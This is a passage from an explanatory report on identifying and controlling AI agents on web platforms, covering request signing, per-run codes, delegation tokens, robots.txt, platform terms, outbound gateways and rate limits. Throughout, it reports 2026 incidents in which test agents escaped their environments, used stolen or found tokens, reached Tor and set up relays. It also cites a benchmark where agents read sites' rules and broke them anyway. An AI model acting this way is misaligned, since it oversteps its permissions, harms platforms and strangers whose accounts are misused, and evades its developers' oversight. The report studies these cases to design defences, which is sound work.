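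Google and Meta have not gone as far. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes a test with some of the AI agents hosted on its infrastructure, and Rijo's article on Googlebot notes that Google signs only some requests from its Google-Agent client. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing requests around 12 October without announcing it. DataDome, a bot-detection company, noticed the signatures on a small number of requests from Meta's Muse agent and its web indexer.

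CHEQ, another bot-detection company, reports that Shopify has authenticated signed requests since May 2026 and lets them qualify for higher rate limits. Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell hosting or bot detection, so it is more reliable on whether a feature exists than on how much traffic uses it.

These signers are consumer products, crawlers and agent-hosting services, but the incidents of 2026 came from training and testing environments. OpenAI's signature on a ChatGPT request doesn't help a platform identify traffic from an OpenAI experiment.

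### From the operator to the run

A platform that knows which operator runs a misbehaving agent may still have to choose between tolerating the agent and blocking all of the operator's users. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* contrasts a crawler, which does one repetitive job for the company that owns it, with an agent that works for many end users. Blocking the operator that signs the agent's requests shuts out all of those users.

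In November 2026 Cloudflare offered a partial answer, a code called a Hashed User ID. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a site can use the code to act against one account behind a shared agent without affecting the agent's other users. But one account may start hundreds of runs, and a developer's own tests may have no user account.

API keys do not distinguish one run from another either. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that anyone can copy an agent, its model or its API key without limit, and that cryptography cannot be used to tell the copies apart. To distinguish two runs, the operator has to give each one something different to present.

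*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes attaching an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about the instance available to whoever deals with it. Two of the problems the IDs are meant to solve came up in July 2026: investigators may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

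Web Bot Auth has room for such an ID. Meunier and Major allow an agent to include extra headers in what it signs, and a run code could be one of them. The code could simply be a random string that the operator records next to the run's logs. To prevent platforms from comparing codes and following a run from site to site, the operator could compute a separate code for each platform:

code = HMAC(secret, run number + platform's domain)

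HMAC is a standard function that mixes a secret key with some text and produces a fixed-length string. An operator could use it to produce a code for each run on each platform, so that all of a run's requests to the hub would have the same code and its requests to a package registry would have a different one. Only the operator, which holds the key, could connect the two. No standard yet defines a header for this code, so an operator and a platform would have to agree on one.

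#### A public name or an opaque code

With a public name, the platform knows whom to contact and can apply its rules without waiting for a reply. But the name is the same for every run, and it publicly links the operator to everything its agents do.

An opaque run code reveals nothing by itself, so the operator can use it without exposing a customer or an unreleased project. The code lets a platform group thousands of requests into one run and block only that run. It also speeds up the operator's search. With a run code from one of the victims, Anthropic could have gone straight to the right log instead of reviewing more than 141,000 runs. But only the operator can interpret the code, so it doesn't help a platform if the operator has deleted the logs or doesn't answer.

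In the Hugging Face intrusion, the operator's name would have been more useful to the investigators than a run code, because they didn't know which company to call. OpenAI, however, had to work out which runs to stop, since about 700 agents took part. A public name for the operator and an opaque code for the run therefore work well together. How complaints use run codes is a matter for abuse desks.

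#### Delegation credentials

When an agent acts for a user, the platform may also want to know what the user allowed. A delegation credential is a signed statement, from the user or a service the user trusts, that an agent may do certain things for a certain time. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes building such credentials on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "sign in with" buttons. This would let users limit an agent's permissions and would create a record of who had delegated what.

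*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a way for agents to identify themselves in ordinary web requests. New headers would state the agent's identity, the user it represents and its intent, and would carry a delegation token. Sites would verify a signature on the identity header against a registry of operators' public keys. The delegation token is a bearer token, so it works for anyone who presents it. OpenAI's agents got into accounts by finding exposed tokens, and a delegation token that an agent left exposed would allow the same kind of access unless it expired quickly or worked only with the agent's own key.

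Some support for delegation already exists where agents connect to tools. *AI Identity* notes that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking agents to tools and data, supports OAuth 2.1 on its web connections. Staufer and colleagues found MCP support in 20 of 30 products. This covers only services that have set up such a connection, not websites that an agent simply visits. Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation. A request may have two signatures, such as one from a user's agent and one from a remote browser, but the second records only that the browser passed on a request the agent had signed.

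### Machine accounts, scoped tokens and commit labels

On a code host or model hub, an agent acts mostly through an account, which may identify it better than a header does. A person or company can register a machine account for software and take responsibility for it. If an agent uses its own machine account, its actions appear under that account's name, and the platform can suspend the account without locking out a human. If it uses its user's account instead, its actions look like the user's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls it nearly impossible to distinguish an agent's actions from a person's when the agent operates that person's browser.

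A scoped token limits what its holder can do, for instance to reading one repository until Friday. It doesn't identify the holder, but it reduces the damage if an agent does more than it should or a stranger finds the token. In May, an OpenAI agent added a file to someone's repository, which a read-only token would not have allowed. A platform can also issue separate tokens to agents and their users, so that its logs show which of them acted.

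Many coding agents label their commits, the saved changes in a project's history, by adding a line that names the agent as co-author. Maintainers can use the label to decide how closely to review a change, and researchers can count labeled changes, as AI World did. Because the label is plain text, a user can delete it or add one naming an agent that had no part in the work. Counts of labels also miss agents that don't add them. A maintainer who needs stronger evidence can require a cryptographic signature on the commit, which proves that the signer holds a particular key, much as Web Bot Auth does.

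All three measures depend on the agent using credentials its operator gave it. They would have revealed little in the July intrusion, where agents mainly used credentials they had found or taken.

### Agents that do not sign

An attacker has no reason to sign its requests, and an agent that has broken out of its test environment probably won't sign them either. Meunier and Major accept this, writing that a site learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature and that their protocol gives the site no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. Anyone running downloaded model weights can also ignore the scheme.

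Whether a developer's own agents reliably sign their requests depends on who holds the key. An agent that holds the key can send unsigned requests, and the key may leak. If the outbound gateway holds it instead, the gateway signs every web request that passes through it, whether or not the agent cooperates. The draft permits this because signing happens at the level of HTTP requests, where a gateway can do it. Meunier and Major also advise operators to use separate keys and directories for agents they want to tell apart. A developer could therefore publish one directory for its products and another for tests that should never reach the internet. A platform that received a request signed with a test key could refuse it and alert the developer at once, without judging whether the request looked suspicious.

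If OpenAI had routed all traffic leaving its research network through such a gateway in July, including traffic from the package mirror the agents used to escape, their first requests to the sandbox of Modal's customer on 9 July would have had OpenAI's signature. That was two days before the agents took secrets from Hugging Face. The attack on Hugging Face would still have been unsigned, because the agents launched it from that sandbox, beyond OpenAI's gateway. But investigators who traced it back to the sandbox could have found OpenAI's name in the logs there, if the customer had kept them.

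A signing gateway is hard to run. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the gateway has to decrypt each request, add the headers and encrypt it again. It can sign only HTTP traffic, so the operator has to block everything else, including connections to Tor, which AISI's agent used. The operator also has to protect the signing key from the agents. OpenAI found that an intruder had held administrative control of its package mirror, and agents with that much control over a signing gateway could send anything under the company's name. Keeping the key on a separate system that records every signature would at least leave evidence of misuse.

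Anthropic's incidents are harder to fix with a signing gateway, because operators can't install one on an internet connection they don't know about. A gateway helps only if the network has no other exit, which the operator has to test rather than assume.

Developers may also be reluctant to sign their agents' requests because signed attack traffic is evidence against them, which is also why platforms want signatures. But signing can protect a developer too. If its agents always sign, an impostor using its User-Agent string is easier to expose.

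Platforms still need defences that work on anonymous traffic. Cloudflare argues that site owners face both wanted bots and unwanted humans, and need to know what a client intends and how it behaves. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services, recommends checking an agent's credentials when it has any and always limiting the action itself, through spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person and a way to undo the result. A model hub could apply the same idea by asking for confirmation before a token that has only ever read files starts to write them. That check would work against a stolen token whether or not the agent signed its requests. Researchers are also trying to recognise unsigned agents by their fingerprints, the technical traces in their connections and browsers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) recorded these fingerprints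 from AI tools sent to test websites. Fingerprinting may show a platform what kind of software is visiting, but not whom to contact about it.

### Privacy and gatekeeping

Signed requests make agents easier to track, and an agent's browsing can reveal a lot about its user. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol reduces anonymity, and they advise against tying a key to an individual, suggesting that it represent a company or a role instead. They also warn against signing details that would let sites connect a user's activity in different places. *Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes headers that include the represented user, which would give every site a person's identity even where the site only needs to know that someone is accountable.

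One reply is to use different tools for different clients. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post, large crawlers can reasonably be expected to identify themselves, while people and the assistants acting for them need a way to show good behaviour anonymously. Privacy Pass offers one way to do this. A client passes a check, such as a CAPTCHA, and receives tokens it can later use at other sites, and the protocol prevents anyone from linking a used token to the original check. This suits someone reading the news through an assistant, but it is of little use after a break-in because it is designed to prevent sites from tracing the operator. A developer testing an agent's hacking skills has a much weaker claim to anonymity than a private user, and naming the company exposes no individual.

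The gatekeeping objection concerns who decides which signatures count. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signed requests but argues that Cloudflare's version puts the company in charge of both judging agents and giving them access, which helps its business but harms the open web. Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents and works with Cloudflare, compares a signed identity to a passport and concedes that its usefulness depends on how many partners accept it. A small developer could publish valid keys and still find that the big filtering companies block its agents.

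Under the protocol, any operator can publish keys and any site can fetch them without anyone's approval. Guerreiro and colleagues also allow anyone to publish a registry of agents, even as a file on a code host. Several competing companies already verify signatures. But many sites let the company that filters their traffic decide which agents to admit, so using the protocol doesn't guarantee an agent access. Cloudflare's new Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which plans to take its ideas on agent identity to standards bodies, had not named its members when Rijo wrote about it in November.

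*Identity Management for Agentic AI* anticipates a two-tier web that admits trusted agents and restricts anonymous ones. Loosemore's checklist for agents that ask a service to act on someone's behalf includes the rule "No signature, no entry." That may be reasonable for a payment or a benefits claim, where a mistake can be costly. Applying the rule to public pages would shut out small developers and private users while doing little to stop an attacker with a stolen account. Platforms can avoid much of the harm by letting unsigned clients read public pages and asking for a signature when an agent tries to write, run code or exceed the normal limits.

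## Stating what agents may access

A platform that wants agents to read some pages and not others has to publish its preferences where software can find them. Most sites use robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on each site. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994 for crawlers such as those search engines use. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, defines the current version, which the IETF published in September 2022.

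### How a client reads robots.txt

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more `User-agent` lines naming the clients it applies to, followed by `Allow` and `Disallow` lines that each give a path. A crawler sets its own name and should include it in its User-Agent header. It looks for groups with that name, ignoring case, and merges them if it finds several. If it finds none, it follows the group marked `*`. If there is no `*` group either, no rules apply.

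To check an address, the crawler compares the address's path with each rule in the group, starting from the first character. The longest matching rule applies. If an allow rule and a disallow rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow the allow rule. If no rule matches, it may fetch the page.

Suppose the model hub at hub.example runs code whenever someone opens a dataset preview, which is expensive. It wants automated clients to read its public pages but stay away from the previews, and it wants a client called LabAgent to keep out of the settings pages too. Its administrator writes:

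```
User-agent: *
Allow: /datasets/
Disallow: /datasets/preview/

User-agent: LabAgent
Disallow: /settings/
```

| Client | Path | Matching rules | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OtherBot | /datasets/rainfall/train.csv | Allow (10 characters) | Permitted |
| OtherBot | /datasets/preview/rainfall | Allow (10), Disallow (18) | Forbidden |
| OtherBot | /models/weather | None | Permitted |
| LabAgent | /datasets/preview/rainfall | None in its own group | Permitted |

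The last row is a mistake by the administrator. LabAgent follows only the group with its name and ignores the general one, so the hub has to repeat the preview rule in LabAgent's group.

A crawler may keep a copy of robots.txt but should not normally use it for more than 24 hours. If a hub forbids an endpoint because it is overloaded, crawlers may therefore keep requesting that endpoint for a day. If the server answers a request for the file with an error code from 400 to 499, such as 404 for a missing file, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server returns a code from 500 to 599 or does not answer, the crawler must treat the whole site as forbidden. After a long outage, for example 30 days, it may treat the file as missing or go on using its old copy.

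These error rules can defeat a platform's intentions. If a hub answers every request from an unwanted client with code 403 ("forbidden"), including the request for robots.txt, the standard allows that client to try every page.

### What the file cannot express

Koster and colleagues state that the rules in robots.txt "are not a form of access authorization". They warn that listing a path makes it public, and they advise sites to protect sensitive pages with access controls such as passwords. A hub that listed its administrative pages in robots.txt would show attackers where to find them.

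The standard has no rule for how fast a client may send requests. Many sites add a `Crawl-delay` line to ask for a pause between requests, but the standard doesn't define that line, so a crawler can ignore it and still comply.

For agents, the bigger problem is that a robots.txt rule applies to a path whether the client wants to read or change something there. Many services use the same address for both, as GitHub's GraphQL interface does for queries and changes. A platform cannot specify in robots.txt that agents may read repositories but not create them, or that a person must approve a new package. To keep out OpenAI's agents on 26 May, Hugging Face could at most have forbidden the paths they wrote to, and its customers' own scripts may need those paths.

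### Whether a fetch for a user is crawling

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies only to crawlers that collect pages in advance or also to fetchers, which open a page because a user asked a question.

OpenAI tells advertisers that its crawlers respect robots.txt and stop immediately if the file disallows access. But its crawler documentation says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, the client that opens pages for ChatGPT's users, because a user starts these visits. OpenAI's commitment to follow the file used to cover ChatGPT-User, but the company later removed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

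Perplexity takes the same view and generally ignores robots.txt for user fetches. Google's documentation puts user-triggered fetchers in a separate class that generally ignores the file. By contrast, Anthropic's stated policy is that all three of its bots respect it, including Claude-User, which fetches pages for users. Southern (2026) compared the OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic policies in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* for Search Engine Journal, and reported European data in which ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the sites that had explicitly listed it. Impostors may account for some of those visits if the data relies on User-Agent strings, but OpenAI's policy permits ChatGPT-User to make such visits.

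The case for exempting assistants from robots.txt when they open a page for a user is that they are doing a browser's job, and browsers don't consult the file. The text of the standard can be read either way. Koster and colleagues' example of a crawler is a search engine that follows links from page to page, but they define crawlers simply as "automated clients", which would include an assistant.

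The comparison with a browser is limited, because a browser normally shows a page only to the person who asked for it. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* tested the search APIs of four developers and the consumer apps of ten services, and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI share fetched pages between users and largely ignore sites' instructions on how long to keep a copy. A page fetched for one person can therefore be used to answer other people's questions for anywhere from 30 minutes to a day or more, which is closer to what a search index does. An agent that chooses its own pages is also less like a browser than one that opens a link its user pasted in.

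This dispute is about products. An agent in a training run or a security test has no user whose wishes could compete with the site's, so even by OpenAI's reasoning its requests should follow robots.txt. That would include the queries OpenAI's agents sent to Wikimedia's data service, to the extent that Wikimedia's robots.txt covered that service.

### How often clients comply

The largest controlled study of compliance with robots.txt predates most of today's agents. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock et al., 2025) used logs of about 3.9 million requests from early 2025 to 36 websites run by the researchers' institution, Duke University. Over 40 days, the researchers tracked 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site, they tested three versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, with each version stricter than the last.

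Bots complied less with robots.txt as its rules got stricter. Bots that collect data for search-ranking tools complied best, search-engine crawlers were among the worst, and AI assistants and AI data collectors came in between. AI search crawlers rarely fetched the file at all. Some of the violations attributed to usually compliant bots came from impostors using their names. The controlled part of the study covers a single university site, so the ranking of bot types may not hold elsewhere.

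Kim and colleagues also cite a much smaller study of seven AI bots. Six had promised to respect robots.txt and did so, while ByteDance's Bytespider had made no promise and did not. This is limited evidence that a company's public commitment is worth having. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* reports newer measurements showing that neither OpenAI's nor xAI's search service honours robots.txt. OpenAI's result also fits its stated policy.

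An AI agent can read a website's rules and still break them. *ScrapeBench* (2026) gave agents scraping tasks on websites, some of which explicitly prohibited scraping, and varied how strongly the prompt raised legal concerns. An agent built on GPT fetched robots.txt every time and the site's terms of service 82.8% of the time, but complied in only 14.2% of cases. A strong legal warning led most agents to stop fetching either document, perhaps because an agent that has decided not to scrape does not need them. Whether an agent fetched the rules is therefore poor evidence of whether it followed them.

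Agents gave reasons for their behaviour in 535 of 1,260 trials. When they scraped a site that prohibited it, the most common reason (69.7%) was that robots.txt permitted scraping, and they disregarded the site's terms. A platform with a permissive robots.txt and strict terms can expect agents to follow robots.txt. The platform can reduce this problem by making the two agree, but robots.txt can't express most of what the terms contain.

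Some sites now enforce limits on access instead of relying on requests. A report from an Internet Architecture Board (IAB) workshop distinguishes declarative measures, such as robots.txt and terms of service, from active ones, such as paywalls. In *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, Fox (2026) advises site owners to block fetchers that ignore robots.txt at the server, by User-Agent string. This works only on clients that identify themselves accurately. Blocks can also affect more crawlers than the owner intended. Fox notes that one Cloudflare setting for blocking AI training also blocks the Google, Apple and Bing crawlers that put a site in search results. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, one large network's default for new domains is now to block bots it classifies as agents from pages that carry advertising.

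### AI Preferences and rule files for agents

The IETF's AI Preferences working group is writing a standard way for sites to state how AI systems may use their content. The group tried to declare the drafts finished but did not reach consensus, and the chairs then aimed for a minimal version, according to IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), a machine-written record of a March meeting. The IETF minutes record that the group had removed many of the contentious terms.

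The August draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has two categories of use, search and training generative models. A site can allow or disallow each use, or leave its preference unknown. If statements conflict, the most restrictive applies. In a companion draft, Illyes and Thomson (2026) put the preference in a response header or a line of robots.txt, such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`. Keller and Thomson state that recipients can choose whether to follow a preference.

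Developers have moved faster on a narrower proposal. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted an individual draft that uses the existing format of robots.txt but names a purpose where the file would normally name a crawler:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This example refuses AI training for the whole site except the press kit. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour such groups. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reported that Microsoft plans to start on 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027, that OpenAI gave no firm date, and that Anthropic has begun building support. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, notes that a general `*` group does not count as a training preference, so no existing file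 states one. A training crawler that obeys the new group may still download the page, because the group covers only what happens to the content afterwards.

Four competitors agreed to read the same line, which shows that developers can settle on a shared rule when it is simple enough. But neither effort helps a platform with agents that act on its systems. The two IETF categories don't even cover an agent that only reads a page to complete a task. Cloudflare's parallel scheme has a third category, `ai-input`, for content that an AI system uses as input. This comes closer, but it still doesn't cover creating an account or uploading a package.

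Several proposals address actions more directly. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which a site lists the interactions it permits, so it could let agents search but not post. In an individual IETF draft from June 2026, Cardillo proposes ai.txt, which would hold a site's policies on training, licensing and particular agents. A separate file, agents.txt, would describe what agents can technically do on the site and how they log in. *terms.txt* (2026) adds payment, and criticises robots.txt and its imitators as declarations that nothing enforces.

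Of these, a list of permitted interactions would be the most useful to code hosts and model hubs, whose trouble in 2026 came from agents writing to their platforms. As with robots.txt, though, an agent can read the list and ignore it. Developers that wanted to comply would also have to support several competing formats, and sites would have little reason to use any of them until large developers committed to one.

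### What GitHub, Hugging Face and PyPI require

For now, platforms put their rules about actions in terms of service and other documents meant for people. GitHub's terms require a human to create each account, so an agent may not sign up by itself. It can work through a machine account that a person sets up, if that person accepts the terms on the account's behalf. GitHub also forbids excessive automated bulk activity, such as spam. AISI's case shows that even an operator with its own security team can violate GitHub's terms.

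GitHub largely lets each project decide whether to accept changes made with AI, and their policies differ. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, has banned contributions made with AI tools since 2024. Fedora, another version, accepts them if the contributor takes responsibility and discloses significant use of AI. Projects usually put such policies in a contributor guide, which an agent may never read.

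Hugging Face lets the owner of a model or dataset require people to apply for access. The owner receives the applicant's username and email address, and approval goes to an individual account rather than to a whole organisation. This assumes that the account holder is the one applying. When OpenAI's agents applied for restricted datasets with strangers' tokens, the owners could only have received the details of people who knew nothing about the applications.

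PyPI's acceptable-use policy forbids excessive automated activity and malware. PyPI also offers an approved way to automate releases, called trusted publishing. A project's owner registers the code repository and the automated workflow allowed to publish the project. PyPI then issues that workflow a token that expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived publishing token for an agent to find. But trusted publishing doesn't stop an agent from publishing a new package.

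### Making the rules bind an agent

The ScrapeBench results are a good reason not to leave compliance to the model. A developer can enforce a platform's rules at the outbound gateway, where the agent's reasoning has no influence on the outcome. For robots.txt this is ordinary programming:

1. The gateway fetches the file from each site before an agent's first visit and refreshes it at least daily.
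2. It selects the group for the developer's declared name, whatever User-Agent string the agent sends.
3. It checks the path of every request and refuses those that the file forbids. If the site's server failed when asked for the file, it refuses them all.
4. It records each refusal with the time, site, path, rule and run.

A gateway can't easily interpret terms of service, so someone at the developer has to read the terms of the platforms its agents use most and turn them into settings.

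| Platform's rule | What the gateway can enforce | What a person has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human must create accounts | Block sign-up pages | Register a machine account in advance |
| No excessive bulk activity | Cap new repositories, packages and comments per run | Choose the cap, or ask the platform |
| Project refuses AI-made changes | Allow pull requests only to listed projects | Read each project's policy |
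| Owner must approve access to a dataset | Block access applications | Apply in the developer's own name |

A safe default for training and testing is to allow reading and block every change on outside services, with exceptions for runs that need to make changes. Blocking all POST requests would also block some reads. Git, the version-control software behind GitHub, uses POST both to copy a repository and to upload changes to it, but at different addresses, so the developer's gateway has to filter by address. Where reads and changes share an address, as in GitHub's GraphQL interface, the gateway has to inspect the body of the request.

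With such a default, a gateway would have refused the agents' writes to Hugging Face on 26 May, provided their traffic passed through it. This would have stopped them from setting up two web relays there, which matter especially because a relay hides a request's real destination. When an agent uses a relay on Hugging Face to reach Google, the gateway detects only a visit to Hugging Face and checks Hugging Face's robots.txt instead of Google's.

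Refusals are also useful as warnings. An agent that meets one refusal and moves on is probably harmless, but one that tries five other ways to get the same access needs attention. If OpenAI's staff had received an alert about blocked writes under six different people's tokens, they would have had a specific reason to contact Hugging Face in May. But someone has to see the alert, and nobody at Anthropic read the evidence in its run records for months.

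Under strict enforcement, agents will fail some tasks because a site forbids a page they need. In a consumer product, the developer can have the user open the page instead. In research, staff can ask the platform for permission or use a copy of the data. Developers have less control over agents that customers build through an API, because those agents send requests from the customer's own systems. Developers can make compliance a condition of using the model and give customers gateway software that applies the rules by default, but they can't check each request.

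## Limiting how much agents ask for

Since robots.txt can't limit a client's speed, platforms set rate limits on their own servers and refuse requests that exceed them. These limits work well against one busy program but much less well against a company that runs thousands of agents at once.

### The load from agents

GitHub's figures show how much traffic agents can add. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents started 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40%. AI World's figure for May is lower, at 10%, but it counts only changes that name an agent as co-author, in a sample of repositories. Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that developers uploaded code to GitHub 17.9 billion times in a year, more than in 2024 and 2025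 combined.

In October 2025 GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale, and GitHub (2026) named the rapid growth of agents in software development as the main reason. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that the company added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during 2026. It also puts monthly commits at 7.4 billion, six times the figure a year earlier. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) gives 2.9 billion for August, so the two figures may not be counts of the same thing.

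Agents have clearly made GitHub busier, but it is harder to blame them for any particular outage. In *GitHub's Recent Crisis Has a Simple Fix*, Tuman (2026) blames them largely because outages became more frequent after a capable coding model came out in November 2025. GitHub attributes its two large August outages to its own failure to add capacity in time, and a search failure in April to a probable botnet attack. On 9 November it posted the notice *Increased timeouts due to surge in anonymous users* (2026) but did not identify the users.

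### The token bucket

Many rate limits work like a bucket of tokens. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and the server adds new ones at a rate of *r* per second until the bucket is full. Each request uses up one token, and the server refuses requests while the bucket is empty. At the start of any period the bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and over the next *t* seconds the server adds at most *rt* more. The most requests a client can make in that period is therefore:

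b + rt

The burst allowance *b* lets a client do a lot of work at once, and the refill rate *r* limits how much it can do over time.

For example, an older configuration of crates.io, the package registry for the Rust language, allowed one publication a minute with bursts of up to 30, as quoted in the forum thread *I may have messed up with crates.io*. A user with the full burst available could publish at most 30 + 60 = 90 packages in an hour and 30 + 1,440 = 1,470 in a day. A person releasing an eight-package project would never notice this limit, but an agent stuck in a loop could reach it within seconds.

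Some platforms count requests in fixed windows instead, which is simpler but allows larger bursts. If a client may make 1,000 requests in each five-minute window, it can make 1,000 at the end of one window and another 1,000 at the start of the next. The server then receives 2,000 requests within a few seconds, even though the client has stayed within the limit.

### Limits at GitHub, Hugging Face and crates.io

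The limits in the table come from GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits* (figures from September 2025), and the Rust project's *crates.io policy update*.

| Platform | General limit | Limit on creating content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | Per hour: 60 requests from an IP address without a login, 5,000 from a user, 15,000 through some enterprise apps | In general, 80 items a minute and 500 an hour |
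| Hugging Face | API requests per five minutes: 500 from an IP address without a login, 1,000 from a free account, 6,000 from each member of an enterprise organisation | Separate limits on new repositories, commits and comments, which it does not publish |
| crates.io | 1 API request a second | 1 publication a minute after a burst of 30 (older configuration) |

Hugging Face sets higher limits for file downloads, at 5,000 per five minutes for a free account, because it has built its systems to serve them efficiently. GitHub also allows no more than 100 simultaneous requests and limits how much processor time a client can use.

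GitHub does not disclose all of its limits and may change some without notice. This makes it harder for attackers to stay just below them, but honest operators can't plan around limits they don't know about and have to rely on the server's responses to know when to slow down.

### What a refusal tells the client

A server that refuses a request because the client has exceeded a limit normally answers with status code 429, "Too Many Requests". It can add a `Retry-After` header, which gives the number of seconds to wait or a time to try again.

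Ideally, a client would slow down before it got a refusal. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, an IETF draft, define two headers that make this possible. A refusal that uses them might look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 429 Too Many Requests
Retry-After: 20
RateLimit-Policy: "default";q=100;w=60
RateLimit: "default";r=0;t=20
```

`RateLimit-Policy` gives the rule, here a quota (`q`) of 100 requests in a window (`w`) of 60 seconds. `RateLimit` shows that the client has no requests remaining (`r`) for the next 20 seconds (`t`). A server can send the same headers with successful responses, so a client with 10 requests left for the next 20 seconds can space them two seconds apart. If a response has both `Retry-After` and `RateLimit`, the client must follow `Retry-After`.

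These numbers are only hints. The server may refuse a client that has quota left, and the headers don't stop a client from exceeding its quota. A client can also use them to calculate a rate that is far too high. In an example from the draft, a server allows 10,000 requests per 1,000 seconds, or 10 a second on average. A client with its whole quota left and 10 seconds until the quota resets could calculate that it may send 1,000 a second. An operator should therefore set its own maximum, regardless of the headers.

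The draft also lets a server give the reason for a refusal in a form that software can read. The reason can be that the client has used up its quota, that the server is short of capacity, or that the server has detected a pattern that suggests a fault or an attack. An operator's software can wait in the first two cases, but in the third it should stop the run and alert someone. The message goes only to the client's software, so a platform that wants to reach a person has to contact the operator's abuse desk.

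The IETF has not finished this standard. In *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, Pardue found the technical design sound but marked the document "Not Ready" because of many smaller problems. Version 11 followed in May 2026. Hugging Face follows version 9, while GitHub uses its own headers, which give the reset as a clock time instead of a number of seconds. An operator whose agents visit both has to write separate code for each.

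### Retrying without renewing the overload

A client that retries immediately after a refusal adds to the load that caused it. The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the client doubles its maximum delay after each failure and picks a random delay below that maximum:

delay = a random number between 0 and min(M, d × 2ⁿ)

Here *d* is the starting delay, *n* is the number of retries so far and *M* is the longest delay the operator will accept. If the server has sent a `Retry-After` header, the client waits as long as the header specifies, then waits for the random delay.

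Randomizing retry delays matters most when many clients fail at once. If a server refuses 1,000 agents at the same moment and they all wait the same time, 1,000 requests arrive together on every retry, however long the delay is. Suppose instead that each agent waits a random time, up to a limit that starts at one second and doubles with each retry. The sixth retries are then spread over 32 seconds, so the server receives about 31 requests a second even if every earlier retry has failed. Polli and colleagues warn that a daily quota can also cause simultaneous requests, because every client that has run out may return the moment it resets. They suggest that servers vary the waiting times they announce.

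GitHub's outage of 17 August shows how much damage retries can do. A new traffic peak overloaded one data centre, and requests for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, began to fail. A bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, then made a single failed request for a Copilot access token trigger several more. According to Techzine's *GitHub outage escalates due to a bug in VS Code*, traffic to the token service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Most of GitHub was working normally by 16:36 UTC, but the token service did not fully recover until 21:02. Engineers had to block some requests and let traffic back in gradually.

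GitHub has since begun applying retry budgets between its own services. A retry budget limits retries to a share of all traffic. If a client may retry once for every ten new requests, its retries can add at most 10% to the load, even when every request fails.

Agents need a retry budget more than ordinary programs do, because the model can also retry a failed step. Suppose a software library tries each request four times, the outbound gateway tries each of those four times, and the agent calls the tool four times. One failed step then produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. The operator can avoid this by letting only the gateway retry, since it handles every run's traffic and can count all the failures together.

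### A thousand agents at once

If a developer runs 1,000 agents and each sends one request a second to the same platform, together they send 3.6 million requests an hour. Each agent would still be within crates.io's limit of one request a second. If each had its own account, it would also be within GitHub's general hourly limit (3,600 requests out of 5,000) and Hugging Face's five-minute limit (300 out of 1,000). The agents could also send Hugging Face 300,000 requests in five minutes without logging in if each had its own cloud address, because each address is allowed 500.

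If the agents share one GitHub account instead, they use up its 5,000 requests in five seconds, unless another limit stops them sooner. They then wait for the same reset and start again together. The account limit protects GitHub, but the developer's work gets done in short bursts with long gaps between them.

| Limit applies to | What it controls | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IP address | Heavy anonymous traffic from one machine | Agents spread over many addresses; it can also block unrelated users who share one |
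| Account | Everything done with one account | A developer with many accounts; an intruder who uses someone else's |
| Run | One agent stuck in a loop | Many runs that each stay below the limit |
| Operator | The total from all of a developer's agents | Traffic that the platform can't link to the operator |

A request limit covers all of an operator's agents only if it applies to the operator as a whole. Hugging Face's organisation plans instead give each member a separate limit, so the total grows with every member added. Tuman argues that agents respond to individual limits by opening more parallel connections, and proposes that GitHub put each organisation's requests in a single queue.

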